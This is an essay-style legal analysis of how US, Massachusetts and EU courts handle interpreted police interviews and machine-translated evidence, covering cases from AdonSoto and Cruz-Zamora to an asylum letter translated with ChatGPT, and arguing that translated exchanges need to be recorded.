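Canadian courts have mostly not extended the right to an interpreter to police-station interviews, where no judge can step in and no court reporter takes notes. *Commonwealth vs. Glenis A. AdonSoto* (2016), a drink-driving case in Massachusetts, involved a police-station interview conducted through an interpreter. The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, upheld the conviction but told police to record interpreted interviews in future.

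At about 2:30 one morning in July 2012, a man driving to work in Stoughton saw a car ahead of him straddling the centre line. He followed it for at least ten minutes, saw it cross the line at the edge of the road about twenty times, and called the police. An officer saw the driver, Glenis AdonSoto, go through a junction without stopping. She smelled of alcohol, her eyes were glassy and she was unsteady on her feet. She answered him in Spanish, and he knew enough Spanish to notice that she was slurring but not enough to give her a roadside sobriety test.

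At the station, the officer called a telephone interpreting service and put the interpreter on speakerphone, but nobody recorded the call. Through the interpreter, he read AdonSoto her rights and asked her to take a breath test, and she agreed. She had to seal her lips around the mouthpiece and blow until the machine signaled her to stop. She didn't seal her lips on any of her three attempts, even though the officer showed her how after the first, and the machine never produced a result.

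The officer told the jury what AdonSoto had said, although he had understood only the interpreter's English. He also described the failed tests, which the jurors could take as a sign that she was too drunk to follow instructions or was trying to cheat the machine. Her lawyer said she failed because the language barrier and the remote interpreter had confused and flustered her. The jury convicted her.

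### Why the conviction stood

AdonSoto argued on appeal that the officer's account of her words was hearsay. Prosecutors can normally use a defendant's own statements against her, but the officer was repeating somebody else's version of them. Justice Geraldine Hines, writing for the court, answered that an interpreter can be the speaker's agent, so that the English counts as the speaker's own. Massachusetts judges had accepted this since 1892 for people who agree to talk through an interpreter. AdonSoto replied that the police had picked this one. Hines agreed that an interpreter supplied by the government is not always the speaker's agent, and she applied four factors borrowed from a federal court:

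| What the court weighs | AdonSoto's case |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the interpreter | The police did, which counted in her favour |
| Whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead or distort | Nothing suggested one, and the interpreter came from an outside service |
| The interpreter's qualifications and language skill | The officer called the interpreter "registered" and "certified", and the defence did not dispute it |
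| Whether later actions fitted the translated words | She nodded, put the mouthpiece to her lips and blew |

A judge can apply all four factors without knowing what the interpreter said in Spanish. The last factor comes closest to testing the translation, but it is weak evidence on the point that mattered, which was whether the interpreter told AdonSoto to seal her lips. If the interpreter had told her only to put the tube to her mouth and blow, she would have done just what she did on the first attempt. Hines concluded only that the interpreter had passed on at least part of the instructions. The officer's demonstration is better evidence, because AdonSoto could see what he wanted and still didn't do it.

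She also argued that she had a constitutional right to question the interpreter. Her lawyer had not raised this at trial, so the judges considered only whether there was a substantial risk of a miscarriage of justice, and they found none. Most of what the officer repeated had nothing to do with whether she was drunk. Her "yes" when asked if she understood the test might have mattered, but Hines thought it added little because the officer had also seen her nod. This reasoning is weak, because a nod in response to a badly translated question proves as little as Efren Diaz's "yes" did.

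The result is still easy to accept. Two witnesses described her driving, and the officer smelled alcohol, which did not depend on the interpreter. AdonSoto also did not identify any mistranslation. She objected only that an interpreter working for the police might be unreliable. Hines found no basis in the record for doubting the translation, but it is hard to see what basis there could have been without a recording of the call.

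### A conduit or a second speaker

The Massachusetts judges avoided deciding whose words the officer had repeated, a question on which federal appeal courts disagree. One view is that the interpreter is a conduit, so the English words are the defendant's. *Confrontation and the Law of Evidence* (Xu, 2014) describes this as a long-standing tool that lets courts infer that the interpreter was the defendant's agent if certain factors are met. The rival view is that the interpreter is a separate speaker who reports what she believes the defendant said, and the defence may cross-examine her about it.

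The disagreement became more important after *Crawford v. Washington* (2004). The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot use "testimonial" statements, which include answers to police interrogation, unless the defendant gets to cross-examine whoever made them, even if a judge considers the statements reliable. If that person is unavailable for trial, an earlier chance to cross-examine is enough.

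The four factors that Hines used come from the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Orm Hieng* (2012) and an earlier case it followed. Detectives in Fresno, California, had found more than 1,100 marijuana plants in a vineyard and the house in front of it, and Hieng sitting outside. He said that a man had offered him $800 a month to sign the lease and sleep there, and that his eyesight was too poor to notice the plants. A federal agent testified to what Hieng had told him in Cambodian through an interpreter, Rithy Lim, including that he would have charged more than $800 if he had known about the marijuana.

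Judge Wallace held that Lim was a "mere language conduit", so the words were Hieng's own and Hieng had no right to confront himself as a witness. Wallace admitted "some tension" between this reasoning and *Crawford*, but his panel had to follow the earlier case unless it was clearly irreconcilable with *Crawford*. Judge Berzon accepted that but wanted a larger panel to reconsider the rule. The U.S. Supreme Court had already required laboratory analysts to testify about their tests, and Berzon pointed out that translation is "much less of a science".

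A year later, the Eleventh Circuit took the other view in *United States v. Charles* (2013). Charles flew from Haiti to Miami with an altered travel document. A border officer who spoke no Creole questioned her through a telephone interpreter. He later told the jury that she had noticed on the plane that "the document was illegal because it didn't fit her profile". The only dispute at trial was whether she knew the document was fraudulent, and the officer's account of the interpreter's words was the only evidence that she did.

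Judge Barkett reasoned that there were two sets of statements, Charles's in Creole and the interpreter's in English. The officer had understood only the English, so he was repeating the interpreter's words, and Charles had a right to question the interpreter. Charles's lawyer could have asked which Creole word the interpreter had translated as "illegal" and what else it might mean. Charles still lost, because she had not objected on this ground at trial and the error was not "plain" when no binding decision had settled the question before her case.

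Even an ordinary word can cause this problem. In a comment for the University of Chicago Law Review, Ross imagines a driver who supposedly confesses through an interpreter to knowing that his car was "loaded". He might have meant with drugs or with petrol.

Barkett describes what happened more accurately, since the officer could not have understood Charles without the interpreter. The four factors also measure reliability, which *Crawford* held was not enough. But cross-examination may achieve less than Barkett hoped. A telephone interpreter who takes many calls a day might well not remember a particular word from a call months earlier, and could then say only that she normally translates accurately. Barkett acknowledged that there may be better ways to check an interpretation, but held that the Constitution guarantees cross-examination.

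A recording makes the interpreter's memory less important. In a later case about recorded calls, the Eleventh Circuit let prosecutors use translated transcripts without calling the translator. A participant in the conversations and an agent who had listened to the calls vouched for the translations, and the defence could cross-examine both witnesses.

The Ninth Circuit (2024) has continued to apply the conduit theory, and the standard for being a conduit can be low. According to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Romo-Chavez* (2012), the judges allowed a driver's translated admissions to a border officer even if the translator would not have qualified as a court interpreter. Berzon, writing separately in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Claudio Romo-Chavez*, called the translating officer's Spanish "quite weak" and thought he could not be a conduit, though she found the error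 harmless. Hines doubted the conduit decisions from before *Crawford*. None of these judges had to consider whether a machine could be a conduit.

### What police must record

Hines thought AdonSoto had a fair complaint that there was no way to check the interpreter, so she announced a new protocol. In future, the court would expect that, "where practicable", "all interviews and interrogations using interpreter services will be recorded". Police must tell the defendant that they are recording, since Massachusetts law prohibits secret recordings. The law treats a defendant who then makes statements as having consented to the recording.

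A defendant's statements can be admissible even if officers fail to record the interview. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had already taken this approach to police interrogations in general, praising recordings without requiring them.

Hines's main reason was that a recording lets defendants and judges evaluate the interpretation for themselves. She also noted that telephone interpreters work in other states and countries and may be unable to testify. The company that Stoughton police used was advertising for interpreters in ten countries.

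Another of Hines's reasons, that a recording would help judges decide whether the right to confront witnesses applied, is harder to follow. That right covers only statements that prosecutors offer as true, and she thought an inaccurate translation would not be offered as true. But a prosecutor who knows that a translation is wrong should not be using it to prove what the defendant said.

She expected recording to take little extra effort. Police already recorded interviews at their stations, so officers would only have to make the speakerphone call in a room with recording equipment and turn the equipment on. She thought it would be "the rare case" when they could not. This is persuasive for an interview at a station, but an officer at the roadside could more plausibly say that recording was impracticable.

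The protocol's wording also leaves a gap, because an officer who questions a suspect in Spanish and writes his report in English is doing an interpreter's job without using interpreter services. In both *Portillo* and *Figueroa*, Spanish-speaking police did the questioning. They recorded the interviews, and the disputes were about who had to translate the recordings.

### Portillo and the price of a transcript

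Massachusetts police had questioned a man named Portillo in Spanish after his arrest on drug charges in 2005, and they taped the interview. Prosecutors eventually gave his lawyer the tape but refused to provide an English transcript, which they estimated would cost $2,120. The prosecutors wanted the officers to refresh their memories by listening to the tape and then tell the jury in English what Portillo had said. If he disagreed with the officers' version, he could ask the court for money to hire a translator.

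In *Commonwealth v. Portillo* (2012), Justice Gants of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the trial judge was entitled to exclude the defendant's statements. Prosecutors who want to use a recorded statement in a foreign language must give the defence an English transcript early enough to settle any disagreement before trial. If the two sides cannot agree, each may offer its own transcript through a qualified translator, and the jury decides which to believe. Gants gave the prosecutors another chance to provide the transcript, but the statements would stay excluded if they refused to pay for it.

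One of his reasons was that a prosecutor who has not had the tape translated can't be sure the officers' testimony matches it, and so risks presenting false evidence. He also doubted that refusing to have it translated would save public money. A competent defence lawyer would need a transcript anyway, and taxpayers would usually pay for it because most defendants are poor.

The ruling gave police an incentive not to record interviews, because taping made the evidence harder to use. Gants accepted that if the officers had never taped the interview, they could have testified from memory in English, and Portillo would have had no way to check their account. *AdonSoto* reduced this incentive four years later by telling police to record when they use an interpreter, but did not remove it, because recording is not a condition of admissibility. A defendant who was in custody or at a place of detention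 can at least ask for an instruction warning the jury about an unrecorded interrogation.

### Lujan and the intern who supplied answers

In 2013, police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, questioned Mihail Lujan about a report that he had touched a patient inappropriately at the nursing home where he worked as a housekeeper. His first language was Moldovan and he knew some Russian, but nobody asked what his main language was. The English-speaking detectives used a 25-year-old student intern as an interpreter, who spoke Russian but no Moldovan. The intern had no certificate and had begun interpreting for the police in high school, when his wrestling coach, a police officer, asked him to.

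The interview lasted two hours, and the police filmed it. In the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth v. Lujan* (2018), the judges used the video and a certified translation to count what had gone wrong:

| What the intern did | Times |
|---|---|
| Asked a question of his own | 33 |
| Left out all or part of what Lujan said | 22 |
| Suggested a word or an answer to Lujan | 16 |
| Mistranslated Lujan's answer | 12 |
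| Mistranslated a detective's question or remark | about 10 |
| Added something to Lujan's answer | 9 |
| Gave an answer without hearing one from Lujan | 9 |
| Asked a different question from the detective's | 8 |

Some of these errors concerned the alleged touching itself. A court-certified interpreter testified that Lujan did not know the Russian verb for "brush", a word central to the investigation, and the intern had led him to adopt it. Anyone with only the English version would have had trouble telling which incriminating words Lujan had introduced. The trial judge concluded that "much of the statement was not his" and kept it out of the trial.

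The appeal judges agreed, because the prosecution had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the statement was voluntary, meaning the product of a rational mind and a free will, and could not do that for words the intern had supplied. Lujan had challenged the statement before trial, so he did not have to show that a better interpreter would have changed a verdict. AdonSoto raised her constitutional argument only on appeal and had no recording to support it.

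The judges did not require certified interpreters in police stations. The Massachusetts Guide to Evidence now cites the case for the rule that police may use an uncertified interpreter if the interpreter is competent.

### Figueroa and the untranslated video

A recording helped Daniel Figueroa much less. A detective in Framingham questioned him in Spanish in 2019 after a fight with two brothers in a park. The police filmed the interview and gave the defence the video, but prosecutors never had it translated. The trial judge followed *Portillo* in part, barring Figueroa's statements from the prosecution's main case but warning that they might be admitted if he testified.

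Figueroa testified that both brothers had tried to stab him and that he had defended himself with a tree branch. The prosecution then called the detective, who said that Figueroa had mentioned neither knives nor a branch in the interview. The jury convicted him of attacking one brother and acquitted him of attacking the other.

In August 2026, the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth vs. Daniel R. Figueroa*. Judge D'Angelo held that *Portillo* does not automatically require a transcript when prosecutors use earlier statements only to rebut a defendant's testimony, though the trial judge may require one. D'Angelo also pointed out that Figueroa had never shown that the detective's translation or memory was wrong, and had not asked for time to get the video translated.

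The detective's evidence was about what Figueroa had left out, but his written report was an English summary of what the detective had thought important, which is poor proof that Figueroa never mentioned a knife. A Spanish speaker could easily have checked by listening to the video for any mention of knives or a branch. Figueroa's lawyer had the video but offered no correction when asking for a new trial, which suggests that the detective was right. Like Arben Kuqo, Figueroa had a recording that someone could have translated, but he did not use it.

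D'Angelo added that "prudence would dictate translating" such an interview and giving the defence a copy. That is good advice, but a prosecutor who ignores it may face no consequence. The opinion also describes *AdonSoto* as "requiring" police to record, which is a little stronger than Hines's wording.

### Recording rules in US federal courts and the EU

The Massachusetts protocol is for police. In US federal courts, the judge decides whether to make a sound recording of an interpreted proceeding. Under subsection (d)(2) of the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure § 1827*, either side can ask for a recording, and the judge must consider the interpreter's qualifications, among other things. In a grand jury proceeding, where a panel of citizens decides whether to bring charges, the judge must require a sound recording of the interpreted part if the accused asks for one.

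Without such an order, there may be no sound recording, because another section of the U.S. Code allows federal courts to take down their sessions in shorthand. A lawyer can ask for a recording without proving that the interpreter has made a mistake, but has to think of asking. The man with the coat had no reason to expect trouble before he said "Pretendía pagar". If his interpreter had been well qualified, a federal judge might also have seen little need for a recording.

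The European Union's Directive 2010/64/EU gives criminal suspects a right to an interpreter during police questioning and in court. The interpretation must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and suspects must be able to complain if it is not. Article 7 requires authorities to note when they question someone through an interpreter, using whatever recording procedure national law provides. A line in the minutes would be enough, and the directive does not require anyone to keep a recording of what was said. Countries may require more, but where they do not, a suspect could have a right to complain about the interpreting and no way to prove what was wrong with it.

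The European Commission (2004) had proposed a much better rule. Article 9 of its draft law would have required an audio or video recording whenever criminal proceedings took place through an interpreter, with a transcript for any party if a dispute arose. The Commission argued that a defendant who complains about poor interpretation needs some way to verify the interpretation. The draft limited the transcript's use to that purpose, so that suspects who needed an interpreter would not gain an advantage over those who did not.

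Governments could not agree on the wider package of rights that included this article. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Framework Decision on the right to interpretation* (2009) reports that the Commission withdrew the package after three years of discussions. The directive that followed in 2010 included only the note.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2018) likewise describes Article 7 as a duty to keep a record of the interpreter's assistance. Most countries met that duty, although one had no specific rule requiring such a record. Fifteen cited a procedure for complaining about the quality of interpretation, and the rest relied on general complaints and appeals. The Commission saw no need to revise the directive.

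EU asylum law has since gone further. According to the *Practical Guide Audio Recording Personal Interviews* (2025) from the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, new legislation requires authorities to audio-record applicants' personal interviews. The University of Liège's *EUDAIMONIA comparative table of institutional design obligations* (2026) lists the new asylum procedure regulation as applying from 12 June 2026. An asylum seeker whose interpreter confuses "released" with "escaped" should now have a recording of the error, but EU law still guarantees a criminal suspect in the same country only a note that an interpreter was present.

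## Machine translation in police stops, asylum claims and courtrooms

Police in Stoughton telephoned an interpreter before they questioned Glenis AdonSoto, but an officer with a translation app can question someone without an interpreter. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search his car. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas excluded the roughly 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine from evidence. A camera recorded the stop but did not capture the wording of the trooper's question.

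### A search request that nobody kept

At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, asked whether Wolting spoke Spanish. He did not, so he sat Cruz-Zamora in the patrol car and opened Google Translate on his laptop. Wolting typed in English. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen, sometimes aloud, and answered in Spanish or a little English.

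Wolting gave him a warning and said "Adios", then called him back for more questions and learned that he had $7,700 in cash in the car. Wolting later testified that he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car, and got the answer "yeah, yeah, go".

The camera picked up Cruz-Zamora's answers and the sound of typing, but not what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen. In the transcript, Wolting asks whether Cruz-Zamora understands, and he says no. After more typing, he says, "Ah okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." Judge Carlos Murguia could only assume that this was when he consented. A few seconds earlier, Cruz-Zamora had said that something was in front of the car "because I'm going to look for it". He may have been reading the translation aloud, but there was no record of the screen to compare with his words.

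Two professional interpreters testified. Johana Garcia had translated the audio, and Sara Gardner had reviewed the video. Google Translate translated "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which it translated back as "Can I find the car". Gardner said the Spanish was literally correct but was not the question Wolting meant to ask. Garcia said it was not quite how a Spanish speaker would ask to search a car. Gardner also counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. At one point he answered, "Do you have a driver for the license?", apparently repeating a garbled question about his driving licence.

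The translation back into English is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second translation can add its own errors. Google also changes the service, and Gardner testified that it uses feedback from users to make those changes. A test run for a hearing in May 2018 therefore could not prove what the screen had displayed the previous September, particularly since Wolting was unsure whether he had typed "the car" or "your car". The interpreters' own reading of the Spanish is more convincing, but they were reading a reconstruction of the original output.

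This uncertainty hurt the prosecution, which had to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". Murguia held that it had not done so. He also refused to infer consent from Cruz-Zamora's standing quietly at the roadside during the search, since Wolting had told him to stand there.

The prosecution then argued that Wolting had acted in good faith. American courts sometimes admit the results of an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on somebody else's mistake, and the prosecutors said the mistake was Google's. They added that an officer who speaks no Spanish can't check a live interpreter's translation either. Murguia replied that an officer might reasonably use the app to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent for a search that would otherwise be illegal. Wolting had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable.

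The prosecutors were right about live interpreters, but that is a reason to keep a record of the exchange, whether a person or a machine translates it. Gardner's complaint that Google Translate could not take context into account is dated, because current systems can use earlier parts of a conversation, but even with a better translation engine, Murguia would not have known what Wolting typed.

### Searches that other judges upheld

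Other judges have upheld searches after similar conversations. Murguia discussed *Salas Antuna*, a Texas case from the previous year, in which an officer used Google Translate to look up the Spanish for a search request and asked "Puedo buscar". The judge there accepted that the officer had relied on the translation in good faith. Murguia pointed out that the Texas officer had first asked in English, and that the driver had responded by opening the boot.

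In *United States v. Garcia-Garcia* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, 2020), Kevin Finn, a Nebraska investigator, used a phone app at a bus station to ask Adan Garcia-Garcia whether he could search his *bolsa*. Garcia-Garcia said yes. He had a small cloth bag on the bus as well as a checked suitcase. Finn searched the suitcase and found heroin. A Spanish-language expert later testified that *bolsa* would not usually mean a suitcase, though it could if the context made that clear.

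Two of the three judges upheld the search. They asked whether Finn reasonably believed he had consent, rather than what Garcia-Garcia privately understood. Garcia-Garcia had responded appropriately to all five questions Finn asked through the app, and when Finn pointed at the suitcase and asked "¿permite?", he raised his hands and nodded. Judge Kelly, dissenting, described the same movement as a quick shake of the head. She also noted that Finn could not remember exactly what he had asked through the app, and that he had a Spanish consent form available but didn't use it.

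A hidden mistranslation helps the defendant less under a test based on the officer's belief. If an app mistranslates the officer's question into fluent Spanish and the suspect says "sí", an officer who knows no Spanish may reasonably believe that he has consent. But the Eighth Circuit judges considered whether a translation came from a reliable source, so an officer who ignores obvious nonsense could still lose.

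In *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (2025), a case before the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, a Kentucky trooper named Whitlock typed questions into Google Translate and showed the Spanish to the driver, much as Wolting had. Ceja-Torres answered in English and nodded when Whitlock asked to search the car. His lawyers offered screenshots of Google Translate mistranslations, such as the Spanish word for "register" in place of "search". Judge Griffin called this a "hypothetical concern" and found no evidence of a mistranslation during the stop.

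Griffin mentions no copy of the messages that Whitlock showed the driver. In Kansas, a gap like this helped defeat the prosecution, but here the defendant lost. One reason is that the trial judge believed Whitlock's account that Ceja-Torres had shown no confusion. The appeal judges could overturn that finding only if it was clearly wrong. But an apparent lack of confusion is no better proof of understanding than Efren Diaz's assurances that he understood his interpreter.

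The screenshots may even have shown a good translation. The Spanish verb *registrar* commonly means "register", but it is also an ordinary verb for searching a person or a car. If the screenshots showed *registrar*, Ceja-Torres's lawyers were complaining about a better choice than *buscar*, which caused trouble in Kansas.

The same word caused the opposite problem in *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania. Corporal Mark Conrad had spoken into Google Translate on his phone, which displayed the Spanish and read it aloud. A video captured the exchange, and the app had apparently used *registrar*. Chief Judge Matthew Brann held that the prosecution had offered no evidence that the word means "to search", though any competent Spanish interpreter could have explained it. An FBI linguist had translated the whole conversation,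 but the prosecutors did not call the linguist as a witness, so Brann relied only on the English parts of the transcript.

The consent would have been invalid even under the FBI translation. Conrad said, "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" In the linguist's version, the app told Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza, "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right." She nodded. Brann thought the translated sentence sounded like an announcement, which Ramirez-Mendoza might have felt unable to refuse. Conrad had also kept using the app after it produced obvious nonsense. Brann recognised that the app had handled much of the conversation reasonably well, but wrote that it "need only fail once to obviate a suspect's consent".

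The judge accepted Ramirez-Mendoza's argument about the translation but still admitted the fentanyl that Conrad had found, because the police can search a car without consent if they have good reason to expect contraband. She had shown Conrad a false licence, and he had noticed other signs of trafficking, including a strong smell of air freshener.

A record can also help the prosecution prove consent. Brann cites a 2020 Georgia case, *Mendez-Bernal*, in which a certified translation of a conversation held through an app helped show that the driver had agreed to a search.

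### Where a speech translation goes wrong

Wolting's system only translated text, while Conrad's also had to recognize and produce speech, which creates more chances for mistakes. A typical speech translator records the sound, turns it into text in the same language, translates that text, and reads the result aloud in a synthetic voice. Each step uses the previous step's output.

If the man with the coat had testified through such a system, it could have misrepresented him in several ways:

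| Step | What can go wrong | Example | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the sound | The software cuts off the start of a sentence or misses quiet speech | "No quería robar" ("I didn't want to steal") loses its "No" | A separate recording of everything he said |
| Turning sound into text | The software confuses similar words, picks the wrong language or loses punctuation | *Pagar* ("to pay") becomes *pegar* ("to hit") | The audio, compared with the Spanish text |
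| Translating the text | The software picks the wrong meaning, guesses a pronoun, or adds or omits something | "Pretendía pagar" becomes "I was pretending to pay" | The Spanish text, compared with the English |
| Reading the translation aloud | The voice mispronounces a name or makes a number unclear | "Fifteen" sounds like "fifty" | A recording of the voice, compared with the English text |

*Machine Translation* (Grace Spulak, 2025) is a guide written for the National Center for State Courts, which advises US state courts. It describes how soft or accented speech, regional dialects and the lack of spoken punctuation can cause errors when programs turn speech into text. Spulak found that one of Microsoft's speech services supported only two of 23 national varieties of Spanish, those of Spain and Mexico. Translation adds other problems. For example, Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she",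 so a program translating into English may guess a doctor's sex from a stereotype.

In Ramirez-Mendoza's traffic stop, the app seems to have made errors in both translation and speech recognition. When she said she planned to call her boyfriend, the English output had "mark" instead of "call". The Spanish verb *marcar* can mean "to mark" or "to dial", so the app probably recognized the word correctly but chose the wrong meaning. When she explained that he was driving from New York to Kentucky and from there to Texas, part of the English came out as "goes Kentucky from fifth and leaves Texas". The Spanish for "fifth" is *quinto* or *quinta*, which sounds a little like the beginning of "Kentucky". The app may well have recognized the second "Kentucky" as one of those words and then translated that word correctly.

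Conrad's request for consent may have gone wrong before translation too. If the app dropped the pause and the question mark from "to make sure, okay?", it was left with something like "to make sure okay". That would explain how a request for agreement became a remark about whether the car was all right. The app's English text might have confirmed this, but Brann had no reason to trace the cause, because the error in the Spanish was enough to decide the question of consent.

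Anyone who wants to correct the system, or find out which other answers it distorted, needs to know what caused the error. If the app misheard the man, a reviewer can discover this only by listening to him, because the app's transcript contains the same mistake as the translation. For example, if the app transcribes *pagar* ("to pay") as *pegar* ("to hit"), the transcript reads "Pretendía pegar" and the English reads "I intended to hit". A certified translator who compares the two will approve the translation because it matches the transcript, even though the man never said those words.

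A reviewer without the audio could miss a large share of errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a system transcribes 95% of sentences correctly and translates 95% of its transcripts correctly, and that the two kinds of failure are independent. About 90% of sentences will come through both steps intact. Nearly half of the rest will have a bad transcript and a faithful translation of it. The reviewer will miss almost all of those, except where the transcript makes no sense.

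Some newer systems translate speech directly into speech, without a text stage. A transcript from such a product may come from a separate program running alongside the translation, so the transcript can be correct when the translation is wrong, or the reverse. The safest evidence is then the audio of both sides. In *Cruz-Zamora*, however, the officer typed the questions, so even excellent audio could not capture them and the text itself had to be saved.

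### AA v SOSHD and the letter that ChatGPT translated

An asylum seeker known as AA appealed to the UK's First-tier Tribunal after the Home Office refused him protection. In *AA v SOSHD*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) quotes from the tribunal's decision of 5 October 2026. AA's lawyers had filed an English letter from a witness, YR, who had known AA in Egypt and taken part in political activities with him. YR certified that AA was one of the Muslim Brotherhood's distinguished members.

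Judge CJ Williams asked YR how he had prepared the letter. YR said that he had written it with somebody's help and that his daughter had translated it. But the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format" or give it "more neutral wording". This sounded like a chatbot talking to its user, so the judge asked about AI. YR then said that he had written the letter himself in Arabic and used ChatGPT to translate it, and that his daughter had compared the two versions to check that the meaning was the same.

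The judge could question YR about this because YR was there to give evidence. But Lee mentions no Arabic original among the documents filed, and without it nobody at the tribunal could have repeated the comparison YR's daughter made. The tribunal had only YR's description of what she did, and as his daughter she was not independent, though she may have done it very well.

The stray sentence proved that somebody had used a chatbot, but not how. Chatbots often add an offer of further help to a straightforward translation, so the sentence fits YR's account, but it would fit equally well if he had asked ChatGPT to make the letter more persuasive. The ChatGPT conversation could have settled this, because it would contain his instructions, the Arabic he entered and every version he received. If YR or his daughter had deleted the last sentence before sending the letter, the judge might never have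 asked.

Williams thought it unfortunate that the tribunal, rather than AA's solicitors, who had filed the letter, had to spot the sentence, and that YR had not provided a statement with a signed declaration of its truth. Mr Lack, apparently representing the Home Office, did not argue that the translation reduced the weight of YR's evidence, given that a person had been involved. The case is therefore poor authority on whether tribunals trust AI translations.

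Mr Lack argued instead that YR's evidence went further than AA's own account of his involvement. If YR had used a vague or polite Arabic expression that ChatGPT translated as "distinguished", the translation could have caused part of the difference between the two accounts. Nothing in the case suggests that this happened, but Riad Aymo nearly lost his asylum claim over a similar difference between "released" and "escaped". YR's Arabic letter, which he had presumably already typed into ChatGPT, would have made it easy to rule out a translation error.

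### What courts are planning

Courts have mostly been cautious about using AI for hearings and more willing to use it for documents and enquiries. In the 2025 guide, Spulak advises courts never to use machine translation for court events, explanations of law or procedure, or long and complex conversations. It may be suitable for brief exchanges outside the courtroom and for drafts that a professional translator reviews.

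Spulak cites a 2021 study of hospital discharge instructions, in which Google Translate's accuracy ranged from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian. Current systems would probably do better, but Bansal and colleagues' results for Oromo show that accuracy still varies by language.

The guide also recommends telling people when a court uses machine translation, getting their informed consent for face-to-face use, and creating a complaints procedure. None of the nine headings for Spulak's recommendations mentions keeping the original speech. This matters most for the complaints procedure. If a woman complains that a clerk's tablet gave her the wrong hearing date, the court needs a record of what the clerk said and how the tablet translated it to resolve her complaint.

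The problem is smaller for documents, because the original stays on file. The Superior Court in Orange County, California, uses a customised version of Microsoft's translator for court information and documents, beginning with Spanish and Vietnamese. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation*, the court hired certified translators and interpreters to check quality, tracked the errors they found and added disclaimers to the translations. A reader who doubts a translation can ask someone to compare it with the English.

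Conversations at a court counter are harder to check. In August 2026, Language Access Advocates, a group of organisations that help people with limited English, wrote to an advisory committee of the Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts. Their *Language Access in California Courts* (2026) reported that at least 32 county courts had used machine translation at counters, clerks' windows and self-help centres at various times since about 2020. Machine translation had produced "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and had turned DUI, the abbreviation for drink-driving, into IUD, a contraceptive. In Yuba County, staff gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence an English application for a restraining order and told her to fill it in using Google Translate.

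Users could at least see that the message about the fever was wrong, but the advocates report that many people left with incorrect or incomplete information about their cases.

California's Judicial Council adopted a plan in 2015 to improve language services, with 75 recommendations to be completed by 2020. The advocates say its promises remain unfulfilled and ask for a full review. California's rules also forbid judges and court staff to put confidential information into public generative AI systems, and the advocates want comparable protection for machine translation. They emphasise review by a qualified human translator, citing a December 2025 federal guide and a May 2026 report by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that both call for human review.

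That is good advice for a form or a website, which a translator can correct before anybody reads it. A translator can only check a conversation at a counter afterwards, from a recording, so a court can't keep a promise of human review of spoken translation unless it records the conversation.

Ireland may use machine translation for more than written documents. In July 2026, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the Irish Courts Service was considering using AI translators. The service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting. Storing the audio would probably cost only a small fraction of any savings.

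Rules for court staff would not have covered Trooper Whitlock, who had used Google Translate with other drivers before he stopped Ceja-Torres, or YR, who translated his letter before it reached a lawyer. Police forces need their own rules for saving translated conversations, and tribunals can ask anyone who files a translation to file the original too.

### A machine compared with a sworn interpreter

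Judges give a court interpreter's oath a lot of weight, as they did in Thomas Lee's case, where the interpreter was a friend of the complainant's husband. A translation program can't take an oath or be punished for lying, though it also has no personal ties to the witnesses. But the oath protects mainly against dishonesty and carelessness, and most of the interpreters in the cases above seem to have been honest people who made mistakes.

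Courts also ask about an interpreter's qualifications, but they don't always get an answer. In *United States v. Saldana-Sanchez* (District Court of the Virgin Islands, 2023), a border officer had questioned German Saldana-Sanchez through an interpreter from the company Lionbridge, who did not testify. Judge Ruth Miller accepted the conduit theory, reasoning that the interpreter "simply repeats what he heard". But she warned the prosecutors that they might have more to prove, because they had offered no information about this interpreter's skill.

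Courts could easily extend her reasoning to a machine, which seems even more like a conduit than a person does, but they should also ask her second question. A judge learns about as little from the name "Google Translate" as from "Lionbridge". The judge would need to know which version produced the translation and how well it handles that language, preferably in speech like the defendant's. An officer's testimony that the answers seemed appropriate, which both Wolting and Whitlock gave, can't replace this information.

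A defendant also can't cross-examine a machine. The Eleventh Circuit held that Charles had a right to question the interpreter who supplied the word "illegal", but American hearsay rules define the maker of a statement as a person. If an app had produced the same translation, there might legally have been nobody to question. An engineer from the company could explain how the system works in general, but probably not why it produced that word.

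With the original audio and the same version of the translation software, an expert could run a sentence again, change one word, and see whether the English changes. A human interpreter can't be tested this way, and the results could be more informative than asking a telephone interpreter to remember a call from months earlier.

Frequent updates can ruin the test. If the company has replaced the version that Wolting used, a translation made today doesn't show whether the one Cruz-Zamora saw was good. Ceja-Torres's screenshots had the same weakness. Some AI systems can also translate the same sentence differently on two occasions without any update, so repeating the translation can't substitute for a copy of the original output.

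A translation program can make that copy easily and exactly, because it already has the words in digital form and only has to save them. To record a human interpreter, a court needs microphones that pick up both languages, including anything the interpreter whispers. Massachusetts judges told police to record interpreted interviews "where practicable". An officer would have trouble arguing that saving two lines of text was impracticable, and two lines are all Murguia needed to see what Wolting had asked and what Cruz-Zamora had read.

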